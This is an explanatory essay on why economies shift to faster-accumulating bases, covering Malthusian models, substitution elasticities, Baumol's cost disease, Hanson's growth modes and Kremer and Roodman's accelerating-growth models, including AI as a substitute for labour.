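# Why societies shift to resources and kinds of mind that accumulate faster

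## What does it mean for an economy to rest on one base rather than another?

Historians commonly divide the human past by how people made their living, first by foraging, then by farming, and for the last two or three centuries by industry. Each change made the human economy far larger, and several economists have looked for a single explanation for all of them. In one proposed explanation, an economy's output depends mainly on its base, a stock such as land, machines, skills or computing power. Now and then people find another base that they can build up faster. The part of society that lives off the new base then outgrows the rest and, given enough time, becomes nearly all of society. Some economists extend the argument to digital minds, meaning software that can do a person's mental work, whether or not it is conscious.

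### Stocks, flows and doubling times

An input is anything used to make output, such as a field, a plough or a farmer's working days. Economists relate inputs to output with a production function, $Y = A\,F(\ldots)$, where $Y$ is output in a year, the inputs go inside the brackets, and $A$ stands for technology, or whatever lets the same inputs yield more.

Output is a flow, measured over a period such as a year, while fields and ploughs are stocks, measured at a single point in time. An economy can raise its output for a while by running down its stocks, as a fishing fleet does when it catches more than the fish can replace. Whole countries do this too. The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2024* estimates the value of national stocks of produced capital (factories, roads), natural capital (farmland, forests, fuel reserves) and human capital (the workforce's skills and knowledge).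 In more than a quarter of the countries covered, yearly output per person grew while wealth per person shrank.

The same accounts give a rough idea of what the present economy rests on. Human capital made up 60 per cent of the world's wealth in 2020, and the value of agricultural land per person had fallen by 24 per cent since 1995. World output grew by more than half over the same period, according to the World Bank's *Revisiting the Measurement of Comprehensive Wealth*. So the base now seems to be people rather than farmland. But the World Bank values human capital as the future earnings of the workforce, discounted to the present. If wages collapsed, that 60 per cent would shrink even if workers kept all their skills. The accounts also leave out the atmosphere, though production depends on it. A base, in the sense used here, is a stock whose size governs how much the economy can make,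 so not everything an economy needs is a base.

To accumulate is to grow by adding to what already exists. Herds breed, firms reinvest their profits, pupils learn, and people copy programs. A fixed factor is an input whose quantity nobody can increase. Land is the standard example, though its uses can change. The English drained swamps, felled forests, and turned ploughland into pasture after plague had reduced the number of ploughmen. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) treats English land as fixed and counts drainage and clearing as investment in capital. This requires only that a larger population must farm worse land, or farm the same land harder, so that each extra worker adds less than the one before. The paper compares this to an ice cream maker who owns one machine and keeps hiring workers.

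Doubling time measures how fast something accumulates. It is the number of years a quantity takes to double, which is about 70 divided by the yearly growth rate in per cent. A quantity growing at 1 per cent a year therefore doubles in about 70 years, and one growing at 5 per cent doubles in about 14.

Suppose an old base yields 100 units of output a year and grows at 1 per cent, while a new one yields a single unit and grows at 5 per cent. If both rates stay constant, overall growth rises only because the new base makes up a growing share of output. After 60 years the new base provides less than a tenth of the total, and overall growth has risen from 1.04 to about 1.4 per cent, which a statistician could easily mistake for noise. The two bases produce equal output after roughly 119 years, when the whole economy is growing at 3 per cent. By year 200 the new base provides 96 per cent of output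 and overall growth is close to 5 per cent.

The economist Robin Hanson draws the same lesson in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which models world output over two million years. He suggests that a new way of growing may be present in small quantities long before it visibly affects the total. The arithmetic overstates the prospects of a new way of growing, though, because it assumes 5 per cent growth continues for two centuries. Many things grow much faster than the economy around them, but Hanson also notes that they almost always slow down once the size of that economy limits them. Sales of a new gadget, for example, can double every year only until most people own one.

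### The Malthusian economy

The textbook case of an economy held back by a fixed factor takes its name from Thomas Malthus, the English writer on population. In a Malthusian economy, gains in output lead to more people, and income per person ends up where it started. CORE Econ's *Explaining the flat part of the hockey stick*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, works through an example:

1. 1,500 farmers share a fixed area of land and each produces 500 kg of grain a year. In this economy that is the subsistence level, the income below which population declines.
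2. A better plough arrives, and output per farmer rises to 600 kg.
3. Better-fed people have more surviving children, so the number of farmers grows.
4. Each farmer now has less land, and output per farmer falls.
5. At 2,100 farmers it is back to 500 kg, and population stops growing.

This works only if extra labour on the same land yields less and less, and population rises when living standards do.

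The algebra is short. In the simplest version of the model that Bouscasse and colleagues use, output per person is

$$\frac{Y}{L} = A\left(\frac{Z}{L}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $Z$ is land, $L$ is the number of people working it, and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much crowding hurts. Call the subsistence income $y^*$. Population stops changing when output per person equals $y^*$, which gives

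$$L = Z\left(\frac{A}{y^*}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

In these formulas, technology affects the size of the population but not income per person. In the CORE Econ example, a 20 per cent better technique eventually supports 40 per cent more farmers, which matches the population formula when $\alpha$ is a little above one half.

A "subsistence" income can be higher than the minimum needed to avoid starvation. *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era* lays out the standard equations, in which births rise and deaths fall as wages rise, and population settles where births equal deaths. A society with fewer births at any given wage will therefore settle at a higher income.

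England's record fits the model fairly well up to about 1600. CORE Econ plots population against a wage index set to 100 in 1860. In 1280 England had just under five million people and an index of 61. The Black Death and later plagues cut the population to 2.3 million, and by the 1490s the index had reached 96. Then the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1610 both were close to their 1280 levels. After that the fit gets worse. Wages rose from the 1620s even though the population did not fall, and in the 1740s the index was 91 when England had about six million people.

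The pull back to subsistence was weak. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of real incomes raised English population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. At that rate, population would have taken more than a century to recover half of a loss the size of the plague's. Earlier estimates they cite for this half-recovery range from 107 to 431 years. With a pull that slow, a few centuries of modest progress could keep wages several times higher than at other times. The model is therefore a good guide to the direction in which a land-based economy drifts, but not to how people lived in any particular century.

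### Three formulas for three eras

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) uses three production functions to summarize the most recent part of economic history and a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

| Era | Output | What is scarce | What people can reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malthusian Age | $Y = A\,F(T, L)$ | Land, $T$ | Labour, $L$, since people have children |
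| Industrial Age | $Y = A\,F(K, L)$ | Labour, $L$ | Capital, $K$ |
| Age of AGI | $Y = A\,F(K, L + M)$ | Nothing in the formula | Capital, $K$, and machines that do human work, $M$ |

In the first era land is the bottleneck, and people multiply until an additional worker produces just enough to stay alive. Then capital replaces land. Firms can build machines much faster than families raise workers, so labour, which had been plentiful, becomes scarce. Output in the advanced countries has grown about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution, and in Korinek's account the return to labour has risen in parallel. The whole forecast depends on the plus sign in the last formula, which means that AI computing power and robots are perfect substitutes for workers, so an economy short of labour can build more of them instead.

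Probably the clearest sense in which an economy can change its base is that it relieves the shortage of the era before. Each step down the column of formulas shows such a change. Land drops out of the formula when capital enters, and labour stops being scarce when machines can be added to it.

The scheme is a drastic simplification, and it begins with the Malthusian Age, so it leaves out foraging. Foraging would be hard to add because foragers also combined land with labour. They would have the same letters as farmers, and the invention of farming would appear only as a rise in $A$. Seed stocks, herds and cleared fields have no symbol of their own. The second and third formulas omit land, though people still need it to produce food, and Korinek later lists land, energy and raw materials among the things that would stay in limited supply after AGI.

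Korinek's account makes it harder to read the table as a history of faster and faster accumulation, because it treats technology, $A$, as the main driver of industrial growth, with capital merely keeping pace. Bouscasse and colleagues come closer to the idea of a changing base, because they attribute much of the speed-up in English output during the Industrial Revolution to the shrinking importance of land in production, and less of it to faster productivity growth.

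### The thesis in four premises

With these terms in hand, the argument about faster bases comes down to four premises:

1. More than one base is in use at the same time.
2. People can build up one of them faster than the others, and can keep doing so once it is large.
3. The faster one can stand in for the older one in producing what people want.
4. People move over to the faster base, or else those who do come to outnumber those who don't.

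Hanson describes something close to this: an old sector and a new sector inside one economy, with the new one growing just as fast even after it dominates. Such cases are very rare, according to Hanson, and the premises show why they might be. A small new sector can easily grow fast alongside an old one, and most economies contain dozens of such sectors, but keeping up that pace at a large scale is much harder.

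Substitution can also fail if the new base only works in combination with the old one, because even a large supply of the new base then adds little. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution. When it is low, long-run growth depends on the slowest-growing input. The World Bank cites this result in arguing that machines and skills cannot make up for every loss of soil and water. Farming and hunting look like the opposite case, since they competed for the same land and labor, and Hanson estimates that farming mostly replaced hunting.

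The last premise covers two different histories. In one, foragers copy their neighbours and take up farming. In the other, they go on foraging, and the farmers' grandchildren greatly outnumber theirs. The totals could look the same in both, but the second history doesn't require anyone to prefer farming, or even to have been offered it.

None of this explains why a faster base appears when it does. Hanson mentions, as perhaps the simplest explanation, that some ways of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

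### Faster growth and better lives

Discussions of the thesis often treat three claims as one: that the new base grows faster than the old, that total output then grows faster, and that people end up better off. Each can be true without the next. In the calculation with the two bases, the new base grew five times as fast as the old for 60 years but had little effect on total output.

Total output can also rise without making anyone richer. The farmers with the better plough increased their annual grain harvest from 750 tonnes to 1,050, but each ended up with the same 500 kg as before. Galor (2010) argues in *Unified Growth Theory and Comparative Development* that for most of human history, the gains from new techniques and new land went mainly into larger populations. The tenfold rise in world income per person happened in the past two centuries, and in Galor's theory it lasted because population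 growth fell and no longer absorbed the gains.

An economy's total output can also shrink while individual workers gain. England's total wage bill, calculated as the wage index times population, was about a quarter smaller in the 1490s than in the 1280s, yet the ordinary labourer earned over 50% more. The Black Death was a disaster for England's total output, but it greatly raised the survivors' wages.

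Korinek expects that the second and third claims will again not both hold in the Age of AGI, at least for people who live by their work. Output would grow faster because nothing in the formula limits it, while wages would fall as machines that do the same work became more plentiful. Korinek thinks a small share of the additional output would be enough to compensate the workers, but redistributing it may be politically difficult.

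## When does a faster-growing base take over an economy?

Growing faster is not enough for a base to take over an economy. It may start so far behind that its fast growth ends before it makes up much of the economy, or it may work only in combination with the old base.

### Two bases that add up

Suppose two bases yield the same kind of output, so that total output is their sum. The old base yields 1,000 units a year and grows at 0.1 per cent a year. The new one yields a single unit and grows at 1 per cent. After 400 years the old base yields about 1,490 units and the new one about 54, which is under 4 per cent of the total. Overall growth has risen from 0.10 to 0.13 per cent a year. The two bases yield equal amounts only after about 770 years. About 230 years later, in year 1,000, the new base supplies nearly 90 per cent of output.

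The time to draw level is roughly

$$T \approx \frac{\ln(\text{old output}/\text{new output})}{g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{old}}},$$

where the $g$'s are growth rates and the outputs are those at the start. Here that is 6.9 divided by 0.009. The logarithm makes a bad start less of a handicap than one might expect: a new base that began at a tenth of a unit would need only about 260 more years. A narrower gap in growth rates does more harm, since halving the gap doubles the wait. The new base also has to keep up its lead for the whole 770 years.

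If an economy's output is the simple sum of what two bases produce, the base that keeps growing faster is certain to take over, because a unit from one base counts as much as a unit from the other.

### Two inputs to one product

Most inputs do not work like that. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, as Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, points out. Economists often describe the range between a simple sum and strict dependence with one formula, the constant-elasticity production function:

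$$Y = (x^r + y^r)^{1/r}.$$

The slow-growing input is $x$, the fast-growing one is $y$, and $r$, which is at most 1, measures how well one replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution is $1/(1-r)$. If it equals 2, a 1 per cent fall in the price of $y$ relative to $x$ leads producers to use about 2 per cent more $y$ relative to $x$. When $r$ is 1, the elasticity is infinite and the formula becomes a simple sum. As $r$ becomes very negative, the elasticity approaches zero and the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Hanson fits a combination of this type to the whole record of world output.

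Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives the growth rate of the total:

$$g_Y = s_x\,g_x + s_y\,g_y, \qquad s_y = \frac{y^r}{x^r + y^r}, \qquad s_x = 1 - s_y.$$

Total growth is therefore an average of the two growth rates, weighted by the shares $s_x$ and $s_y$. If each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output, these weights are also the inputs' shares of income. This is useful because statisticians can observe income shares but can't observe $r$ directly.

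The ratio of the shares, $s_y/s_x$, equals $(y/x)^r$. Since $y$ grows faster, $y/x$ rises without limit, so the long-run shares depend only on whether $r$ is positive, zero or negative.

When $r$ is above zero, the elasticity is above one, and economists call the inputs gross substitutes. The faster-growing input's share then rises towards 100 per cent, and total growth rises towards that input's growth rate.

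At $r = 0$ the formula as written breaks down, because it contains $1/r$. Economists get round this by giving the inputs weights that add up to one:

$$Y = \left(a\,x^r + (1-a)\,y^r\right)^{1/r} \;\longrightarrow\; x^{a}\,y^{1-a} \quad \text{as } r \to 0.$$

This limit is the Cobb–Douglas function. Neither input takes over, because the price of $y$ falls just fast enough to cancel the growth in its quantity, and the shares stay at $a$ and $1-a$. Total growth is the average of the two inputs' growth rates, weighted by these shares.

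When $r$ is below zero, the inputs are gross complements, so the fast input's share shrinks towards zero and total growth falls to the slow rate. Trammell illustrates this with a desert where a few people own all the oases. Any one of them gains by digging another. If they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price drops so much that their combined income is lower than before.

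The table applies the formula to the two series from the first example, now treated as quantities of two inputs. It gives total growth in per cent a year.

| Elasticity | $r$ | Year 0 | Year 400 | Year 770 | Year 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (simple sum) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| 1 (equal weights) | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

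In the bottom row, the new input is so scarce at first that it earns nearly all the income, and the economy grows at close to the fast rate for centuries. Someone living in year 400 might well conclude that the new base had already taken over. Then the input becomes plentiful, and growth falls to a tenth of what it was. In the top row, an observer in year 400 would see almost no change, even though growth is about to rise tenfold. A few centuries of growth figures could therefore mislead people badly in either direction if they didn't also know the income shares and whether those were rising or falling.

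The table also takes both growth rates as given, but people can use output to build more of a base. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) simulates an economy where labour is constant, capital becomes 10 per cent more effective every year, and people invest part of output in more capital. With an elasticity of 1.25, growth accelerates without limit and goes off the chart after about 70 years. With an elasticity below one, long-run growth in output per person is zero, even with the same yearly improvement in capital.

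### Baumol's cost disease

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), the economist William Baumol gives the best-known account of how the slower-growing part of an economy can set the growth rate of the whole. He divides the economy into a progressive sector, where output per hour of work grows steadily, and a stagnant one, where it hardly grows. Manufacturers can keep cutting the hours of work that go into an air conditioner because buyers don't care how many it took. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and critics would object to any attempt to reduce it.

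Workers can move between the sectors, so wages in both rise roughly together. In the factory, higher output per hour offsets the higher wage. Musicians' output per hour stays the same, so concerts become steadily more expensive relative to air conditioners. This rise in relative cost is called the cost disease.

What happens next depends on the buyers. If they always divide their spending between the two in the same proportions, each sector keeps its share of the workforce, but concerts become an ever smaller part of what the economy produces. If instead they insist on the same mix of concerts and air conditioners, workers have to keep moving to the concert hall. Baumol shows that total output then grows at the rate

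$$\frac{g}{1 + K e^{gt}},$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of output per hour in the progressive sector, $t$ is time in years, and $K$ is the starting number of stagnant-sector workers for each progressive-sector worker. Suppose half the workers start in each sector and $g$ is 2 per cent. Total output grows at 1 per cent in the first year. A century later 88 per cent of the workers are in the stagnant sector and growth is down to 0.24 per cent, though the factories are improving as fast as ever.

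Baumol expected some trades to absorb more spending and others to die out. Families would keep paying for college, so education would take a growing share of their income. Stately homes, which need many servants, had already nearly disappeared because even the wealthy could do without such houses.

Farming's falling share of the economy does not by itself show that a faster-growing base displaced it. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones) notes that agriculture's share of output has been falling towards zero, and suggests that agriculture's own fast progress may be a reason. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that total factor productivity growth (the part of output growth that growth in measured inputs does not explain) averaged 3.3 per cent a year in US agriculture from 1950 to 2021, compared with 1.2 per cent in private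 business as a whole.

There are two reasons not to overstate the cost disease. First, its measured effect is small. Nordhaus examined 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012 and found that goods with falling relative prices tended to lose share, but this slowed the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1 per cent a year. Second, Baumol was too confident about which activities would stagnate. He thought an activity's technology determined whether its productivity could keep rising, and he gave retailing as an example of a service where it could not. But in Jones and Tonetti's figures, total factor productivity in American retailing grew at 1.7 per cent a year between 1987 and 2017, the same rate as in car manufacturing.

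### The case of computing hardware

The history of computing hardware suggests that faster growth alone is not enough for a base to take over an economy. Few mass-produced goods have ever improved so fast for so long. According to Nordhaus, the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014. Jones and Tonetti report that chips now hold 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s.

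Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts American growth at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, with no lasting change when computers arrived. By Nordhaus's figures, growth in total factor productivity peaked in the 1950s and averaged only 1.0 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014. Jones notes that a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion very quickly.

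Steady overall growth is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Suppose the stock of computing power, properly valued, grew at 30 per cent a year and earned 4 per cent of income. Weighted by that income share, it would contribute 1.2 percentage points of growth, more than half of a 2 per cent total. Growth could have stayed level because computers made up for a slowdown elsewhere. Jones suggests in lecture slides with the same title that electricity, semiconductors and the internet may have kept growth from falling, but nobody can observe how the economy would have grown without them.

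The share of income is a better test, because a base that is taking over must earn a growing share. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American private business income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. Businesses have vastly more computing power than in 2000 but spend a smaller share of their income on it, as expected when the elasticity is below one. However, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published the underlying data in 2024, so they miss much of the recent spending on AI chips.

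Hardware didn't always behave this way. Nordhaus estimates how computers substitute for other kinds of capital from changes in their relative price and in their share of the capital stock:

| Period | Computers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–89 | 1.33 | 2.65 |
| 1989–2000 | 1.05 | 3.64 |
| 2000–15 | 0.60 | 1.25 |

For the first few decades, computers gained share as they got cheaper. They stopped gaining around 2000, while software continued to gain. These estimates are rough, and they compare computers with buildings and other machines, so they don't measure how well a computer replaces a worker. But they make it hard to believe that a single elasticity holds for all periods.

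### When a complement becomes a substitute

Most economists think that capital and labour, taken as a whole, have been complements. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this result robust for the United States. Jones and Tonetti cite recent estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour that range from about 0.3 to 0.7. Trammell also argues that if a hundred workers and a thousand robots were equally good at the same work, making the robots 1 per cent better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 per cent better. Yet most innovations save labour, which suggests that machines have not been able to replace it.

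Nordhaus is less sure. He estimates that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in American business from 1948 to 2014 was 1.08 if technical change favoured neither, and 0.66 if it had a steady bias. The long-run outcome depends on whether the elasticity is above or below 1, and the data do not establish which assumption is right.

Even a precise estimate would describe only the techniques in use when the data were collected, and people who expect machines to replace workers base much of their argument on this limitation. In Nordhaus's aviation example, cutting an aeroplane's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but an airline that wants more planes in the air still needs more pilots. Removing the last pilot, as in an autonomous drone, ends that need. A series of similar-looking improvements can thus make workers more productive until the last one replaces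 them.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show how such a switch could happen without any improvement in the machines. In their model people can turn capital $K$ into equipment, which needs workers, or into robots, which do the work themselves:

$$Y = A\,(zK)^{\alpha}\,\bigl(L + \theta(1-z)K\bigr)^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $z$ is the fraction of capital used as equipment, $L$ is the number of workers, $\alpha$ is the share of income that equipment earns, and $1/\theta$ is the cost of a robot that can do one worker's job.

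1. While capital is scarce, wages are low and a robot costs more than it is worth, so $z$ is 1. Capital and labour then combine with an elasticity of one, and neither takes over.
2. As capital per worker grows, wages rise, but the cost of a robot stays the same.
3. Once capital per worker passes $\frac{1}{\theta}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, building robots pays. If $\alpha$ is one third, this happens when capital per worker exceeds half the cost of a robot.
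4. From then on, capital and labour are perfect substitutes at the margin. Workers still add to output, but output can keep growing through capital alone, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

An economist who carefully estimated the elasticity during the first stage would still get the future wrong. But the model assumes that people could build a machine able to do all the work if they were willing to pay for it, so it provides no evidence that they could.

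In a more gradual version of the same argument, the shift happens task by task. Jones and Tonetti note that when machines improve relative to workers, firms also give machines tasks that people used to do. This makes it easier to substitute capital for labour than if the division of tasks were fixed. According to Aghion and colleagues, automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, while adding capital to tasks already automated lowers it. They say economists don't yet know enough to tell which effect will be larger, and a few tasks that machines cannot do might hold back total output for a long time.

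I find no way to use past data to rule out a switch of this kind, and the same data can't establish that one is coming.

The elasticity for computers has moved in the opposite direction, from above one to below it. Anyone forecasting a switch therefore needs separate evidence about which jobs machines can do without human help. If the switch did begin, machines' share of income would grow even as their prices fell, as computers' share did until about 2000.

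## Does the long record show a series of ever faster eras?

If people have moved from one base to another, each faster than the last, world output should have grown at a steady rate for long stretches, with a jump to a higher rate between them. Robin Hanson looked for this pattern in estimates covering two million years and found three stretches of steady growth, which he calls growth modes. Other economists interpret much the same figures as a single process that has been speeding up all along. The disagreement matters because a single process needs no change of base. If more people have more ideas, and use them to produce more food, which supports more people, growth can keep speeding up while the economy rests on the same base.

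### Fifty-four estimates

Nobody recorded world output until recently, so Hanson started from a series that the economic historian Brad DeLong had derived from population estimates. DeLong assumed that people were slightly richer where population grew faster, using a simple linear relation between income and population growth that seems to hold at low incomes. Hanson measures world product by the number of people it could support at subsistence. For most of the series, this figure is little more than an estimate of population.

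DeLong's figures for the time before 10,000 BC came from a single author's speculations, which were by then forty years old. Hanson replaced them with two newer population estimates. The first, based on genetic evidence, was about ten thousand people around two million BC. The second was half a million people between one million and 500,000 BC, which Hanson entered at 750,000 BC. The other 52 data points all fall within the last twelve thousand years.

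He fitted two curves to the logarithm of this series. The first is a plain sum of four terms, each growing at its own constant rate. The second combines three terms with the constant-elasticity formula, in which the power $r$ sets how sudden each transition is. The version of May 2000 gives these results:

| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Largest term from | Doubling time, constant elasticity | Largest term from |
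|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| (no name) | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson puts the average error at 1.8 per cent for the sum and 1.7 per cent for the second formula, which he prefers. He tried the second formula because the sum's 58-year term bothered him. The term corresponds to no way of life, and it seems to be there only because a plain sum can't change growth rates gradually enough to follow the Industrial Revolution.

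He revised the paper again in October 2000. The later abstract still describes three modes, each about a hundred times faster than the one before. A summary that Finney (2001) posted to a mailing list gives a doubling time of 904 years for farming and the same doubling times as before for the other two modes, so the estimates probably changed very little.

### The two transition powers

In the second fit, $r$ is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson calls modes with $r$ below one complements, because together they make more than their sum, so by his convention industry complements farming. Economists usually draw the line at an elasticity of substitution of one, where $r$ is zero. An $r$ of 0.094 gives an elasticity of $1/(1-0.094)$, or about 1.10, so by this standard farming and industry are weak substitutes.

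This matters because industry eventually takes over only if $r$ is above zero. Hanson gives no margin of error for 0.094, so it's hard to know how much weight to put on its sign.

The other power, 2.4, lies outside the standard production function, where $r$ can't exceed one. The usual formula would turn it into a meaningless elasticity of about −0.7, but it can still sensibly describe a curve. With a power of 2.4, two equal terms combine to make only 1.33 times either one, while a plain sum would make 2 times. Hunters and farmers get in each other's way, as one would expect, because they want the same land.

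In the same exercise with 0.094, two equal terms combine to about 1,600 times either one. On Hanson's parameters, the industry term in 2000 was only about a ninth as large as the farming term, yet the two combined to more than 500 times the farming term alone. So the terms can't be the output of actual farms and factories. Hanson acknowledges the difficulty, noting that if the new mode overtakes the old one only in 2020, much of the economy outside farming must belong to the "old" mode.

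### Why the faster modes came late

Both formulas, read literally, imply that every mode was running from the beginning. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that the seeds of farming and industry would already have been present among our ape-like ancestors, only too small to notice. A farming sector that fed a few million people around 4856 BC, and had doubled every 909 years until then, would have fed less than one person some twenty thousand years earlier. Going back to two million BC would halve that amount about two thousand more times.

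A new mode must therefore have started at some point, which fits Hanson's suggestion that each mode needs an economy of some minimum size. In a looser version, a bigger economy gives people more chances to stumble on a new mode. Either way, transitions should come when world product reaches certain sizes.

The idea is reasonable, but it doesn't identify what had to reach the minimum. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of notes on Nick Bostrom's book about machine intelligence, says nobody has a good account of what made those two periods special. People have proposed many causes for the Industrial Revolution, but none of them obviously happened exactly twice.

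### A doubling time of weeks

Hanson then asks what another transition like the earlier ones would look like. In the preferred fit, farming doubled about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. He gets a third ratio by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. The largest brains doubled in size roughly every 34 million years, so hunting doubled about 150 times as fast. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each ratio gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

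He illustrates how sudden this would be with a transition that starts to affect growth in 2041. By 2047 in this example, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had in the two million years before. The dates are much less certain than the growth rates, because they depend on what one assumes stays constant between modes. The sample dates include 1976 and 1996, which had already passed when he wrote, and others from 2067 to 2120.

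He seems to have become more careful as he revised. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" such a change within a century. The later text, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, says "could see", and the abstract says the record "weakly suggests" it.

The agreement between the three forecasts is less impressive than it looks. One ratio comes from the growth of brains, which Hanson admits isn't obviously growth in world product. Another depends on a 6.3-year doubling time that the world economy has never reached. The plain sum, which fits almost as well, gives anything from about three weeks to four years.

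### Growth since 2000

Hanson tested his method by fitting it only to data up to 1900. The four-term sum then predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000. It actually grew 37-fold. That is impressively close, although nobody in 1900 would have known to use four terms. His preferred fit did worse, predicting a 22-fold rise, mainly because it put the transition to industry around 2060 instead of 2020.

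The years since Hanson wrote provide a fairer test. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman's account for Open Philanthropy, the American foundation where he worked. Over the same years, Hanson's sum implies growth by a factor of about 2.4, and the preferred fit implies 2.7. The preferred fit therefore implies average growth of 5.2 per cent a year, compared with actual growth of about 3.7 per cent.

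Growth was also supposed to be accelerating. Hanson's parameters give 5.5 per cent a year in 2020 and 7.7 per cent in 2100, rising towards 11 per cent. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, from 2004, Hanson still describes the economy as slowly approaching a six-year doubling time. Two disappointing decades don't refute a curve that covers two million years, and on these parameters growth wouldn't reach 10 per cent until about 2240, but so far there has been no sign of the predicted acceleration.

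If the true doubling time of the industrial mode is 19 years, industry grows only about 48 times as fast as farming. The forecast doubling time for the next mode then changes to between four weeks and five months, depending on which of the two economic ratios one uses.

### More people, more ideas

The main alternative to the growth-modes account starts from the Malthusian economy, in which better techniques lead to more people. In a 1993 paper, the economist Michael Kremer added the assumption that more people also lead to better techniques, because each person has a small chance of having a useful idea, which everyone can then use.

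The algebra takes three lines. In the Malthusian model, population $L$ is proportional to $A^{1/\alpha}$, where $A$ is technology and $\alpha$ measures how much crowding hurts. If technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people thinking, then

$$g_A = cL, \qquad g_L = \frac{g_A}{\alpha} = \frac{c}{\alpha}\,L, \qquad L(t) = \frac{\alpha}{c\,(t^* - t)},$$

where $c$ measures how inventive people are. Twice the population grows twice as fast. The last expression, a hyperbola, goes to infinity at the date $t^*$.

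A more general version lets the growth rate of some quantity $y$ rise with its size to a power $B$:

$$g = s\,y^{B}.$$

If $B$ is zero, $y$ grows exponentially, but for any $B$ above zero the growth rate rises and $y$ reaches infinity after $1/(Bg)$ years, where $g$ is today's growth rate. Kremer estimated $B$ at 1.22 from population figures up to 1960, which means that the population's growth rate rose by a factor of about 2.3 each time the population doubled. He also found that, among regions long out of contact with each other, those that started with more people had made more technical progress. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on the shape of the world population curve, though it comes from only a handful of regions.

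In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had already fitted such a curve to two thousand years of population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date they evidently picked as a joke. But world population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, because richer families began to have fewer children. Kremer's loop depends on new ideas leading to more people, and this change broke that link.

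Output still grew at a fair pace, which is one reason Roodman uses world product instead of population. Richer societies can put money into research even if they don't have more children. He gives an example in which the inputs are labour, capital, skills and technology.

1. People have one unit of each and produce one unit of output a year.
2. Over a generation they reinvest enough to double every input. Twice the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and twice the technology doubles it again, to 4.
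3. With four times the output, they can add four units to each input where before they added one. Each rises from 2 to 6.
4. Three times the inputs and three times the technology make nine times the output, or 36.

Growth speeds up because technology makes every other input more productive. The textbook model of the economist Robert Solow rules out this acceleration by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. Roodman finds that when output can be reinvested to increase every input, steady growth is almost impossible, and the economy either declines or grows ever faster. On this view, acceleration is easy to explain, but the steady growth of American output per person, at about 1.7 per cent a year for two centuries, is hard to explain.

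### Growth with random shocks

Roodman's other contribution is to take bad luck seriously. Kremer's statistical method adds a separate random error to each stretch between estimates. In history a shock lasts. If a plague delays the wheel by a thousand years, everything the wheel would have led to comes late as well. Informally, Roodman's equation is

$$g = s\,y^{B} + \delta + \text{shock},$$

with a fresh shock at every instant and $\delta$ standing for steady wear or renewal. Each run of the equation is an alternative history. In a set of twenty runs that all start from the world of 10,000 BC, one economy takes off by 3000 BC and others still haven't by AD 5000.

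The model, fitted to world product from 10,000 BC to 2019, gives $B$ as 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate rises by nearly half when output doubles. That effect is much weaker than Kremer's estimate, but output still becomes infinite in finite time, with 2047 as the median year. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the explosion possible rather than certain, but the chance of avoiding it was about one in $10^{69}$. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not that output will really become infinite. He thinks the economy might shoot up, most plausibly through AI, or collapse if it uses up something it needs.

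Most of the actual record lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, which appears to support continuous acceleration. The model does less well on a harder test, in which Roodman refits it using only the data up to a given date and checks where the next figure falls. The figure for 1820 is at the 95th percentile of what the data up to 1700 would suggest. Those for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th, even though the model had by then been refitted to include the earlier high figures. Since 1990, four figures in a row have been lower than the model would suggest. If the model were right, the results would be scattered evenly, without such runs.

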